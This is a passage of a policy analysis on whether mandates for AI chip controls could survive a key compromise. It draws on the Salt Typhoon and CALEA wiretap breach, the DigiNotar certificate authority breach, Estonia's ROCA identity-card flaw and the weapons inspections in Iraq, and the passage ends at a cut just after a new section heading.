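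Greece kept built-in wiretaps after the breach. A decree setting out procedures for lawful interception took effect on 10 March 2005, the day Vodafone told the government about the breach. Vodafone later made its wiretap system more complete than it had been before the breach by buying the management software it had lacked. This software records each authorised request, so an auditor can compare the requests with the taps that are running.

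### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group that the American government says China sponsors. The public learned that the group had broken into American internet providers from the *Wall Street Journal*, which reported it in September 2024. In October the newspaper added that the hackers might have had access for months to the systems that carriers use to answer wiretap orders.

The FCC counted at least eight affected American companies. The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* reports at least nine, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The hackers took records of who called whom, when and from where, and in some cases intercepted audio and text. They reportedly focused on about 150 prominent people, including Donald Trump, JD Vance and members of Kamala Harris's staff.

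Landau, a computer scientist at Tufts University and a long-standing critic of CALEA, was more worried about the wiretap orders. With a list of the people under surveillance, China would know which of its agents the FBI had found and which it had missed. Landau wrote that the breach "almost certainly" resulted from CALEA, but acknowledged that nobody had released technical details. In *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), the FCC instead emphasized the role of publicly known software flaws and other avoidable weaknesses.

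Both accounts can be true, since poor security may have let the hackers in and the wiretap systems may have given them something valuable to find. But they suggest different remedies. A government that blames neglected maintenance can ask for better maintenance and keep the mandate, which is roughly what the American government did.

### The response in Washington

In December 2024 federal cybersecurity officials advised people at high risk to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which only the sender and recipient can read. CALEA does not cover these messaging services, so officials were in effect telling the most likely targets not to rely on the networks that the law kept open to wiretaps. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, there were signs as late as February 2025 that the hackers were still active.

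Even the proposals of Senator Ron Wyden, one of the strongest critics of surveillance in Congress, would have made the wiretap systems safer without removing them. He wrote to the Justice Department and the FCC, asking the department to stop seeking back doors in communications technology, investigate the carriers for negligence and put more effort into holding American companies liable. He asked the FCC to write rules that fully implemented the security CALEA already required. He then introduced a bill that would have forced the FCC to regulate the carriers' security, as CyberScoop reported in *Wyden legislation would mandate FCC cybersecurity rules for telecoms*.

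On 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that section 105 obliged carriers to secure their networks against all unlawful interception. It reasoned that if only authorised interceptions may take place, carriers must prevent every other kind. It thought they were unlikely to manage this without basic precautions such as changing default passwords and requiring more than a password to log in. The ruling took effect at once. The commission also proposed rules that would have required communications companies to maintain plans for managing security risks.

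Three industry associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling. On 20 November 2025, under new leadership, it did so by two votes to one and dropped the proposed rules. The FCC now held that section 105 covered only interceptions within a carrier's "switching premises", not its whole network. It also said that it could not enforce the Act without first adopting rules, and that the withdrawn ruling did not address the real threats. Carriers had promised to fix known flaws faster, tighten access to their systems and share more information about attacks.

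The majority had a reasonable legal argument, because the limit to switching premises is in the Act and the earlier commission had sought no public comment. Its claim that cooperation was working had weaker support, since it relied heavily on the carriers' own account of what they had done. The dissenting commissioner argued in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) that the breach had shown how few incentives companies had to fix such weaknesses. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also opposed the reversal, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FCC votes to reverse telecom security rulemaking issued under Biden* (2025). The industry associations welcomed the reversal in a *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), saying companies needed to respond quickly to complex threats.

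In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat who had condemned the reversal, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced a bill for voluntary security standards. A working group of companies, experts and officials would write the standards and review them every two years, and carriers could ask an independent assessor to certify that they comply. A House report in August 2026 had found that three Chinese state carriers still had equipment and network links in the United States, and connected these to Salt Typhoon (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says*).

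Nobody in Congress seems to have seriously tried to repeal the wiretap mandate. The most prominent challenge came from Blaze, by then a professor at Georgetown University, who testified to a House committee in April 2025. He argued that the law had barely changed in three decades while networks had become much easier to attack. Schneier (2025), in *Arguing Against CALEA*, quotes his conclusion that something like Salt Typhoon "was inevitable" and would probably happen again without significant changes. But in a passage that the blogger Alec Muffett reposted, the minimum Blaze asked for was continuing security tests and wiretap functions that stay off until someone needs them.

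By the end of 2026 the duty to provide wiretaps was the same as before the breach. Regulators had tightened the security requirements for ten months, then gone back to relying on voluntary fixes. The breach had not deterred other governments either. In July 2026 Wyden urged the Trump administration to oppose a Canadian bill, C-22, that he said would force American companies to conduct secret surveillance, according to his office's *Wyden Demands Trump Admin to Protect Americans from Surveillance Backdoors* (2026).

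### Why the mandate survived

CALEA stays in force until Congress passes another law, and the FCC has no power to repeal it, so the law's supporters did not have to win a new vote after the breach. Embarrassing them was not enough to end the mandate, which would have required a majority for repeal. Key escrow, by contrast, had needed willing companies.

Police also had no ready substitute. Congress had passed the law because the old way of tapping a line no longer worked, and removing the new systems would not have restored it. After the breach, investigators with a court order could still use the systems to tap a telephone, though a foreign government might find out whose it was.

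The carriers had already paid for much of the system. According to Landau, the $500 million fell well short of the cost of converting old equipment, which led to several court fights. For newer equipment, the carriers generally bore the cost themselves, either developing their own wiretap systems or buying them from manufacturers. Outside firms emerged to handle the connection to the police. This past spending doesn't justify keeping a bad system, but it meant that repeal would save the carriers much less in 2025 than it would have in 1995.

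The carriers' behaviour is the clearest contrast with Clipper. Industry had turned against key escrow because companies feared losing customers to unregulated competitors. Carriers had no such fear about CALEA, because it binds every carrier in the American market. After Salt Typhoon, the industry associations campaigned against the new security duties, which would have cost money, but not against the existing wiretap duty.

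Entrenchment could explain why the wiretap systems stayed mandatory, but two cases are not enough to distinguish it from other explanations. Both parties could blame a foreign culprit for the Salt Typhoon intrusions and attribute them to known software flaws unrelated to the mandate. The secrecy of the technical details also made the case against CALEA harder to prove. Congress might have considered repeal more seriously if the culprit had been harder to blame, or if there had been clear evidence that the intruders got in through the wiretap systems.

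Critics reply that the law survived through inertia rather than restored trust. Landau describes a long series of ignored warnings. Civil liberties groups objected in 1997 that nobody had settled the security procedures. In 2010 an IBM researcher found that a published design for wiretapping internet traffic could let unauthorised people intercept it. Landau asked FCC staff in 2011 whether they had checked how an attacker might break into the wiretap systems, and they said they had never thought about it. A former technical director at the NSA told her that the agency had found security problems in every wiretap-capable switch it tested.

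This history supports the critics for the years before 2024, because officials who had never examined the danger cannot have decided that it was worth accepting. After Salt Typhoon they knew of the danger, but they still argued about how to protect the systems and hardly at all about whether to have them. The advice to use encrypted messaging also suggests that officials did not regain confidence in the networks. However, wiretaps need a legal order and a working switch and do not depend on the customer's trust. The mandate was not discredited, because the legislators and police who sustained it did not withdraw their support.

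### Where AI chips differ

An AI chip regime would be harder to sustain without trust than the wiretap systems were. Police could still use those systems after the breach, but licences and attestations lose their purpose once a thief can forge them. A law requiring chips to carry these checks could stay in force through inertia, as CALEA did, without achieving anything.

The wiretap systems were also easier to repair. Carriers could install updates, change passwords and restrict access without replacing the equipment, whereas a compromised key fixed in silicon may require a new chip. Customers who had lost confidence could encrypt their messages and keep their telephones, but the owner of a chip with a compromised firmware key has no comparable protection to add.

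CALEA had been law for almost 30 years when Salt Typhoon became public. A chip mandate would probably start as gradually as CALEA did, applying to new products while older ones remained in use. If a key leaked in the first year, few regulated chips would be in service, and the mandate would have little of the entrenchment that protected CALEA.

The largest difference between CALEA and an agreement to control AI chips is that no foreign state had to consent to CALEA. The carriers operated under American law and could not leave the regime without leaving the American market. China was the suspected intruder, but its opinion had no bearing on whether the wiretap systems stayed. A chip agreement might need China as a member, and China might also be the first suspect after a key theft. It could withdraw without any action by Congress.

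## DigiNotar: a certificate authority closed and web certificates continued

In 2011, an intruder gained control of the signing keys at DigiNotar, a Dutch company whose signatures browsers around the world accepted as proof of a website's identity. Neither the Clipper chip nor the wiretap systems are known to have failed because of such a compromise. The intruder used the keys to sign hundreds of false certificates, and someone used one of them to spy on Google's users in Iran. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt within four weeks of the news, but browsers still rely on the same kind of certificate.

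### How a browser decides which websites to trust

A website's certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain name, such as google.com. Companies called certificate authorities sign these statements. An authority normally uses its root key only to certify intermediate keys, and signs websites' certificates with those. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of the public root keys their makers accept. When someone visits a secure site, the browser follows the signatures from the site's certificate up to a root key on its list, much as a distant party checks an AI chip's attestation. By default, any authority on the list can sign a certificate for any website, so an intruder needs to break into only one. There were hundreds of certificate authorities in 2011, according to *diginotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011), a warning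 from the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. The built-in root keys do the same job as a public key fused into a chip, except that a software update can remove them.

### The break-in

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries. Besides ordinary website certificates, it sold legally binding electronic signatures and issued certificates under the Dutch state's root key, which secured services such as vehicle and property registration. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report by the security company Fox-IT, reconstructed the break-in from the disks of 265 computers. The intruder took over DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011, then worked through the office network and reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July. The intruder first tried to sign a false certificate the next day and succeeded on 10 July, producing a certificate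 valid for every address ending in google.com.

DigiNotar kept its private keys in a tamper-resistant signing device, in a room that staff entered with a hand scan and a PIN. These precautions failed because the intruder controlled the servers that sent signing requests to the device. An employee had to insert a smartcard to activate a key, but DigiNotar left some keys active all the time so that its software could sign routine lists of revoked certificates. The intruder could therefore use those keys to sign without copying them.

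The investigators identified 531 false certificates, all from issuing authorities below DigiNotar's main root. The intruder also controlled the root's server, and the root key was active. The investigators found no evidence that the intruder had signed with the root key, but they could not rule it out because DigiNotar had stored its logs on the compromised servers and the intruder had tampered with them.

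DigiNotar discovered false certificates on 19 July, when staff repaired a routine test and it flagged certificates missing from the office records. The company revoked the ones it found, hired an outside security firm, and by the end of the month believed the incident was over. But it had missed the Google certificate, whose serial number survived only in a deleted database file. It did not warn the browser makers. The Dutch government's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011), a letter from two ministers to parliament, says that DigiNotar never told the government either.

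From 4 August, someone used the Google certificate on a large scale to impersonate Google in Iran. The attackers probably corrupted the servers that turn website names into network addresses, so that users reached an impostor site, which the certificate made look genuine. They could have read e-mail and collected passwords. Many browsers sent requests to DigiNotar's server to check whether the certificate was still valid. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 network addresses in those requests, 95 per cent of them in Iran. The number of victims is less certain, because people can share an address and some older browsers did not make this check.

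The attack was discovered because Google's Chrome browser made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. On 28 August an Iranian user posted Chrome's warning on a Google help forum. A German government security team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar. The company revoked the certificate on 29 August.

### Removal, takeover and bankruptcy

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, removed DigiNotar from its list that week. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) explains that DigiNotar had kept quiet for six weeks, although some of the false certificates were for one of Mozilla's own sites. Attackers were already using the false certificates, and nobody could say how many more existed. At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first made an exception for certificates under the state's root key. It dropped the exception a few days later, after the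 government withdrew its assurance that those certificates were safe. The Register reported that Google permanently blocked all DigiNotar certificates in Chrome.

The government changed its mind on 2 September, when Fox-IT told officials that the intruder might have forged government certificates too. According to *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, a review by the justice inspectorate (Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie), officials feared that browser makers might reject every certificate under the Dutch state's root, including those from other suppliers. Ministers decided to renounce DigiNotar publicly and take over its certificate systems to "isolate" the problem to one company. DigiNotar's American owner, Vasco, agreed that night.

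Replacing the certificates was harder than renouncing the company. Tens of thousands were in use, many of them on links between computers, where no person could click past a warning. Microsoft planned to block all of them in its next monthly update. Officials saw that the public would stop believing the government if it called the certificates safe and Microsoft then rejected them, but that calling them unsafe might itself cause disruption. They asked Microsoft to delay the update in the Netherlands, and it did.

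The Dutch telecommunications regulator ended DigiNotar's registration on 14 September, and the court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. DigiNotar's government certificates stayed valid until 28 September, and many others until November. The tax administration kept some longer, with added safeguards, and accepted what it considered a minimal risk.

### Repairs and public logs

The Dutch government commissioned a study of the certificate systems it regulated and reported the results in another letter to parliament, *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2012). The researchers blamed DigiNotar's management but also found that standards and supervision had not kept up with the threat from hackers. They saw no near-term replacement for the technology. The government required its suppliers to separate their systems better, keep fuller logs, scan for weaknesses every month and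 hire testers to attack their defences every year. It also urged customers to keep a reserve certificate from a second supplier. Ordinary website certificates had no regulator, and the minister promised to seek a European law to cover them.

Engineers at Google designed the most important repair for those certificates, a scheme called Certificate Transparency. An authority submits each new certificate to public logs run by several organisations. Each log returns a signed receipt, and browsers that enforce the scheme refuse a certificate without enough receipts. Anyone can read the logs, so website owners can watch for certificates they never requested. Log operators can add entries but can't secretly remove or change them, because each log publishes a short mathematical summary of its contents, and a summary made after such a change would not be consistent with the earlier ones.

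A thief with an authority's private key can still sign a false certificate, but has to publish it before these browsers will accept it. If the scheme had existed in July 2011, Google could have found the false certificate about seven weeks before the Iranian user's warning.

The logs proved useful in October 2026, when a researcher showed that eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, had generated eight intermediate keys so badly that anyone could work out the private keys from the public certificates. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a public notice about the flaw, says that Firefox and Chrome blocked the certificates on 17 October, the day the researcher reported it. Apple and Microsoft followed within three days. The keys had been exposed since April 2025, but the logs contained no certificates signed with them from that period, so browsers that enforce logging could not have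 accepted a forgery. Fox-IT had no comparable record that could clear any of DigiNotar's keys.

Chrome then moved to drop an eMudhra root as well, according to eSecurity Planet's *Chrome Removes eMudhra Root* (2026). Slashdot's *As eMudhra Exits Cert Business, Users Face New PKI Trust Decisions* (2026) reports that eMudhra decided to leave the global market for website certificates. Blocking was less complete outside browsers. Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* warns that some command-line tools on its computers could still accept the certificates until a later software update.

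Browser makers also remove authorities that have not lost a key. In 2025 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and Netlock in Hungary. Google complained of "patterns of concerning behavior", as quoted in Unmitigated Risk's commentary *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI*. The cut-off applied only to certificates issued after 31 July 2025, so websites had time to find another supplier.

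### Discrediting a keyholder and discrediting a system

A keyholder is discredited when the people who relied on its signatures stop accepting them, and the whole system is discredited only if they stop accepting that kind of signature from anyone. DigiNotar was discredited, but the web certificate system was repaired and stayed in use.

Comodo, a much larger certificate authority than DigiNotar, was breached in March 2011 but stayed on the browsers' lists of trusted authorities. An attacker used a partner's account at Comodo to obtain nine false certificates, including some for Google, Yahoo and Skype. According to Mozilla (2011), Comodo noticed almost at once and revoked them. Mozilla contrasted Comodo's prompt report with DigiNotar's silence. But Comodo's breach was also smaller and better contained, and some commenters on Mozilla's announcement suspected that the company was too big to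 remove. Others replied that punishing an authority for a breach it had reported would encourage the rest to hide theirs.

DigiNotar's customers could switch to other certificate authorities, which sold the same product and whose keys the breach had not compromised. Browser makers could remove DigiNotar from their trusted lists within days, without its consent. One critic said Mozilla had acted as judge, jury and executioner. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla answered that DigiNotar had no right to be included in Firefox, and that leaving it there would endanger far more people than removing it. A slower, more formal process might have been fairer to DigiNotar's customers, but it would have left users exposed for longer.

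The lack of a substitute protected the certificate system. SCL's *The DigiNotar Case*, a legal commentary, asked whether licensing should replace the whole system, but acknowledged that people depended on the internet and had no alternative. Two experimental projects, Perspectives and Convergence, offered to reduce browsers' reliance on certificate authorities by checking whether independent observers saw the same certificate for a site. Veditz said that Mozilla was watching both but had no plans to build either into Firefox. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought that the attack had eroded public trust, but websites needed certificates regardless. The survival of web certificates is therefore weak evidence that people still had confidence in them.

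### What would change with AI chips

If an AI chip maker held the only root key for its chips, it would be much harder to stop trusting than DigiNotar was. A website can buy a certificate from another company in an afternoon, but the owner of 10,000 Nvidia chips cannot ask another company to vouch for them unless Nvidia or a government has arranged it. If checkers stopped trusting Nvidia's root, all of its chips would lose their proof of identity at once. Nvidia's position would be closer to Comodo's than to DigiNotar's, because the people deciding whether to remove it would know how much they stood to lose.

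Attestation would be the easiest part to repair, because the remote party holds the public root key, as a browser does, and can replace it. The chip maker could create a new root key and use it to recertify the public key of every chip in its factory records. This could restore attestation without new chips, if the records were accurate and the thief could not also forge firmware.

A chip that checks licences and firmware against one fused key, with no spare, resembles a browser that can never remove DigiNotar. Browser makers, by contrast, expect to replace root keys even when nobody has stolen them. Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles* sets a 15-year limit, after which Firefox stops accepting a root key for websites.

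Browsers accept a certificate signed by any one of the authorities they trust. Building keys from several authorities into a chip would help only if the chip used them differently. If any one of ten authorities could sign a licence, a thief could forge one by stealing any of ten keys. The quorum that Petrie suggests would avoid this weakness by requiring several authorities to sign. The chip could also keep working after one key leaked if enough authorities remained to form a quorum.

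Updates are also less reliable when the chip's owner is the person its controls restrict. Most people want their browser to reject impostors, so they benefit from an update that removes a bad key. A smuggler with a forged licence would refuse any update that made the chip reject that licence. Public logs have the same limitation. They could expose false certificates for nonexistent chips, because the remote party checking a certificate could insist on a log receipt. But a forged licence could go straight from the thief to the smuggler without appearing in any log, unless the chip were also built to demand a receipt.

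In one respect, a chip regime might recover more easily than DigiNotar did if an intruder used a licensing authority's signing device but never copied the key. DigiNotar's false certificates remained dangerous after the intruder had gone. Petrie's licences work only once and for a limited amount of use, so forged ones would soon run out once the authority shut the intruder out. If the intruder had copied the key, however, a government takeover of the signing system, like the one in the Netherlands, would achieve very little.

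Chip controls would be easier to give up than web certificates, which had no substitute. Online shops and tax offices needed certificates to do their work, but most AI companies could train their models just as well without a licence check or a location report. A government that dropped these controls after a key theft could still rely on export rules and physical inspections.

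## Estonia's identity card: a flawed chip and a state that kept the system

In 2017, researchers found a flaw in the chips of about 800,000 Estonian identity cards, which more than half the population carried. Unlike DigiNotar's customers, who could buy certificates from another company, the government could not replace the cards in time. It repaired them with a software update and kept both the electronic identity system and online voting. The case is closer to AI chips than web certificates are, because the flaw was in hardware that the state had already handed out. But nobody stole a key, and officials know of no case in which anyone exploited the flaw.

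### What the card did

An Estonian identity card is an ordinary identity document with a chip that holds private keys. With a card reader, the holder can log in to online services, vote from home and sign documents with the same legal force as a handwritten signature. A private company, SK ID Solutions, issues the certificates for the matching public keys.

Close to 5,000 public and private services relied on the card, and for most of them paper was no longer an acceptable alternative, according to *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), by the state's IT agency, the Information System Authority (RIA). The fullest account of the crisis is Valtna-Dvořák's thesis, *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (2020), which draws on 32 interviews with 41 officials and experts who handled it. The interviewees said that doctors needed the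 card to open medical records, and that some essential services had no other way to log in.

The interviewees thought that between 150,000 and 200,000 people could hardly manage without the card's electronic functions, while almost 100,000 holders of affected cards had never used them.

### Keys with a hidden structure

The affected cards used RSA, a common method of signing and encrypting. An RSA private key consists of two large prime numbers, p and q, and the public key contains their product, N. In 2017 nobody knew a practical way to recover two randomly chosen primes from an N of 2,048 bits, the usual length at the time.

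Infineon, the German company that made the chips, supplied a software library that did not choose the primes at random. It built them to a formula, probably to save time. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, worked out the formula from statistical patterns in a large number of keys, without seeing the code:

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

M is a known number (for a 2,048-bit key, the product of the first 126 primes), and "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. Only k and a vary from one prime to the next, and they provide far too little randomness. For a 512-bit key, the formula reduced the number of possible primes from about 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁹⁹.

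The formula also made the keys easy to recognise. The primes p and q each have the same remainder as some power of 65537, so their product N does too. Anyone can test a public key for this in microseconds, and a randomly generated key almost never passes.

Computing the private key takes longer. The attacker guesses a, which gives the remainder of p, and then uses Coppersmith's algorithm to find k. The full M allows far too many values of a to try. But the algorithm needs only about half the bits of p, so the researchers replaced M with a smaller number that divides it, which left far fewer guesses. A 2,048-bit key then took at most 100 years on one processor core and 50 on average, which is equivalent to about 18 days on a thousand cores.

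Certification had not caught the flaw. Products containing the library had passed two recognised security standards, although Infineon did not provide the library's source code, even for certification.

The flaw exposed many individual keys, but it was not a root key compromise. An attacker had to repeat the calculation for each card. Experts cited in *Survey*, a report by the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, put the cost of cracking every faulty card at about €60 billion, or some €80,000 each. SK ID Solutions' signing key was unaffected, so the company could still certify new keys for the same cards. The closest equivalent in AI chips would be a fault in the attestation keys of individual chips that left the key used to certify them safe.

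### From the warning to the repair

The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017, but usable information took six months to reach Estonia. Valtna-Dvořák recounts that Austria sent other European governments a notice about an affected card, but it was so general that Estonian experts did not see its relevance. In June, Infineon's representative in Estonia said the fault Austria had reported did not affect Estonian cards. On 30 August the researchers warned RIA themselves, through personal contacts. They planned to publish their method two months later.

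Prime Minister Jüri Ratas told the public about the flaw on 5 September. The official announcement, RIA's *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017), called the risk theoretical. According to ERR's *Potential security risk could affect 750,000 Estonian ID cards*, one minister said the risk was serious, but not serious enough to cancel the cards.

Local elections were weeks away, and online voting was due to open on 5 October. On 6 September the National Electoral Committee decided to go ahead with it. ERR's *EKRE challenges electoral committee's decision to allow e-voting* reports that the Conservative People's Party, EKRE, appealed and demanded paper ballots only. The Supreme Court rejected the appeal. According to ERR's *Supreme Court rejects EKRE's appeal of e-vote in upcoming elections*, the court held that the committee had to cancel online voting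 only if someone was sufficiently likely to exploit the flaw, and that it also had to consider whether the abuse could significantly affect the result. The court thought this unlikely because cracking enough cards would take too much time and money. That argument would have failed if someone had stolen the issuer's signing key, because forging a thousand identities would then have taken little more time or money than forging one.

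Meanwhile, engineers were preparing an update to repair the card. The card's firmware happened to include a library for elliptic-curve signatures, which the flaw did not affect. The update switched the card to that method and gave it new keys and certificates. Holders could install the update at home or at a police service point. Officials rejected a completely new mechanism partly because European certification would have taken too long.

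RIA released the software on 25 October and began the main round of updates on 31 October. RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) acknowledges that the updates immediately ran into technical problems. The interviewees said the renewal had started without testing, but RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*, from earlier that autumn, describes tests, so the problem may have been too little testing rather than none.

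The researchers published their method that week, and at midnight on 3 November the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. Ratas said the threat "has become real", according to ID.ee, the card's official website. The cards remained valid as identity documents, and holders could still update them online.

Police service points stayed open longer, and temporary ones opened in shopping centres. Many people in the queues rarely used the card electronically, and they delayed others who needed it for work. Mobile-ID, an alternative that runs on a phone's SIM card, was unaffected, but new users needed a valid identity card to activate it.

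About 330,000 people had updated their cards by early December. RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) gives a final count of 494,000 by the end of March, or 95 per cent of the cards in electronic use. The government then revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 other cards, most of them unused electronically for a year. As the contractor Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* explains, older signatures kept their legal force because each carried a time stamp that could prove the holder had signed before the flaw became known.

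Spain, whose identity cards also used the chips, revoked the affected certificates in November 2017 before it had an update to offer, so its citizens lost the cards' electronic functions while they waited for one. RIA, which has an interest in saying so, argues that suspension and remote updates spared Estonians this loss, and the difference was real. The interruption also did less harm in Spain than it would have done in Estonia, where more services relied on digital identity than in any other country. Both countries kept their electronic identity cards.

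### Trust and use afterwards

Between 8 and 14 September, the polling company Kantar Emor asked 1,468 people which online activities they considered necessary, repeating a question from April. The share who considered online voting necessary fell from 66.9 to 63.8 per cent, and the share who considered it unnecessary rose from 27.6 to 31.8 per cent. The company's analyst called the changes marginal. If the April sample was about the same size, the rise is probably not due to chance alone, though it is small. Almost everyone still considered online banking and tax filing necessary. But the poll did not measure whether people thought their cards were safe, and it took place eight weeks before the suspension.

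Mihkel Solvak, a political scientist at the University of Tartu, told ERR that he had expected more damage. He also suggested that online voting might have peaked at about a third of votes, but its share later rose, according to figures from e-Estonia's *i-voting the future of elections*, the European Commission's *E-participation* and ID.ee.

| Election | Share of votes cast online |
|---|---|
| Local, 2013 | 21.2% |
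| European, 2014 | 31.3% |
| National, 2015 | 30.5% |
| Local, October 2017 | 31.7% |
| National, 2019 | 43.75% |
| European, 2019 | 46.7% |
| National, 2023 | 51.2% |

The 2017 election came after the announcement but before the suspension, when officials still described the risk as theoretical. The 2019 elections are a better test, because by then the public knew that the state had been forced to block the cards. But online voting had been growing since 2005 and might have grown faster without the crisis.

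Solvak (2019) found in *Online Elections* that people generally come to trust online voting before they first try it, so the later growth in its use is hard to reconcile with a widespread loss of trust. He put average trust at nearly 70 per cent between 2005 and 2019, though an average over 14 years could hide a dip in 2017.

A survey of 1,005 Estonians a year after the crisis also looks favourable. In SK ID Solutions' *Usage of and trust in various authentication means in Baltics and Finland* (2018), 94 per cent said they used the card to log in, and respondents ranked it the most trustworthy of seven methods, including logging in with Facebook. But SK ID Solutions, which issues the card's certificates, commissioned the survey, and it was conducted online, so it probably missed many people who avoid online services. The ranking also shows only that respondents trusted the card more than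 the alternatives.

Continued use may also reflect dependence more than trust. Valtna-Dvořák's interviewees thought that convenience outweighed security worries and that people would not consider going back to paper. One believed that trust in technology generally had fallen, though not trust in the card or the state. The thesis also suggests that one cracked card would have discredited the system. The crisis did not test this, and the figures for trust and use might have been much worse if a newspaper had found a victim.

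Estonians still disagree about how far to extend online voting. In November 2026 the Supreme Court overturned a decision that would have allowed voting by mobile device for the first time, according to ERR's *Estonia's top court overturns decision to allow mobile device voting in 2027* (2026).

### The card maker and the next generation

Estonia changed its card supplier soon after the crisis, but it had chosen the new one before it learned of the flaw. The police board signed the contract in April 2017, more than four months before the warning reached Estonia. ERR's *Supreme Court rejects appeal of ID-card producer regarding public tender* reports that the French company Oberthur Technologies, now Idemia, won the five-year contract, worth about €40 million. It was to replace the existing maker, Gemalto, when Gemalto's contract ended in 2018. Gemalto challenged the award, but a court found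 it lawful in December 2017, according to CEE Legal Matters' *Pohla & Hallmagi Successful for IDEMIA France in Dispute with Gemalto*.

The purchase is therefore weak evidence that a government will pay for new hardware after a security failure, because Estonia had placed the order before the crisis and only had to leave it in place. Identity cards also expire, so the state has to keep buying them, whereas AI chips have no expiry date that would force anyone to pay for a redesign.

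The state sued Gemalto over a different fault from Infineon's. In September 2018 the police board broke off settlement talks, which surprised the company (Gemalto 2018), and sued for €152 million. According to ERR's *Gemalto*, the board accused the company of breaching its contract by generating private keys outside the cards' chips. A key generated elsewhere could have been copied before it reached the card. Gemalto called the sum disproportionate and went to court itself. The parties later settled.

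They also disagreed about the original warning. The head of Gemalto's Estonian subsidiary claimed that he had tried to alert the authorities in the summer of 2017 and that they rebuffed him. Ratas and a former president strongly denied it, according to ERR's *Former ID card manufacturer Gemalto files against PPA*. Like the Dutch government after DigiNotar, Estonia blamed its supplier and kept using the same kind of system.

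### What an AI chip regime could copy

Estonia's government told the public about the flaw six days after the researchers' warning. The insiders, who were judging their own work, believed that this openness preserved trust, and contrasted it with a similar problem in 2011 that the state had kept quiet. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, pointed out that in late September RIA advised only regular users to renew their cards, although other people's cards had the same flaw.

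A chip regime could copy what went well in Estonia by requiring manufacturers to report flaws quickly and protecting outside researchers who find them. But a stolen root key would be harder to detect, because the theft would leave no pattern like the one in the keys that let academics discover Infineon's flaw, and a government that had stolen a root key would have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

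Estonia's most valuable technical advantage was the ability to update the cards. RIA acknowledges that the damage would have been much greater without the additional libraries on the card. Designers of an AI chip could add a second signature method alongside a spare root key before manufacture. The card could also replace its own faulty keys, which an H100 cannot do because its private key is fused into the chip. Estonia's repair also relied on the issuer's signing key still being secret, which would not be true after a root key compromise.

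Political support crossed some party lines. Ratas's Centre Party was known for opposing online voting, and about half its voters considered it unnecessary, but as prime minister he promised to fix the cards and defended the system. EKRE's appeal shows that the support had limits. A chip regime could seek the same protection by winning over both main parties before a breach, so that whichever was in office would have a reason to repair the regime.

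Estonia's hardest advantage to reproduce would be its users' dependence on the system. Estonians updated their cards because a blocked card kept them out of services they used every week. AI companies could come to depend on attestation in a similar way if their customers insisted on it to protect confidential data. Those companies would then have their own reason to want a compromised key replaced, though they would have no such reason to want an operating licence repaired.

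## Weapons inspections in Iraq: hidden cheating and hidden spying

Estonia could repair its identity cards on its own, but arms inspectors need the inspected state to let them in and other governments to believe their reports. Inspections in Iraq failed in two ways in the 1990s. Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and after inspectors found it in 1991, governments gave the agency stronger powers. Later, the United States used a second inspection body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), to eavesdrop on Iraq's leaders. Newspapers exposed the eavesdropping in January 1999, and the UN Security Council replaced UNSCOM that December.

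The spying did more to shape UNSCOM's successor than to end UNSCOM. By the time stories about the spying appeared, Iraq had already stopped cooperating and American and British forces had bombed the country.

### What routine safeguards checked

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids its members to acquire nuclear weapons, apart from the five powers that already had them. Every other member must accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) describes how these safeguards worked under the standard agreement, which the IAEA published in 1972. A state declared its nuclear material and reported how much moved through each facility. Inspectors checked those reports to notice in time if the state diverted a "significant quantity", roughly enough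 for one bomb.

Checks of this kind can detect missing material only if the state declared it. The agreement limited inspectors to certain points inside declared facilities, so they learned little about anything else in the country. In theory, the IAEA could demand a "special inspection" elsewhere. Kelley (2023), who took part in the Iraq inspections, argues in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the agency has almost never used this right, because such a demand could provoke a major crisis, and has in practice forfeited it.

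Iraq had ratified the treaty in 1969. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that the agency visited Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research centre, twice a year. Inspectors saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site. Rosenthal and colleagues note that Iraq did some of its secret work in buildings next to the ones the agency was inspecting.

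### How inspectors found the programme

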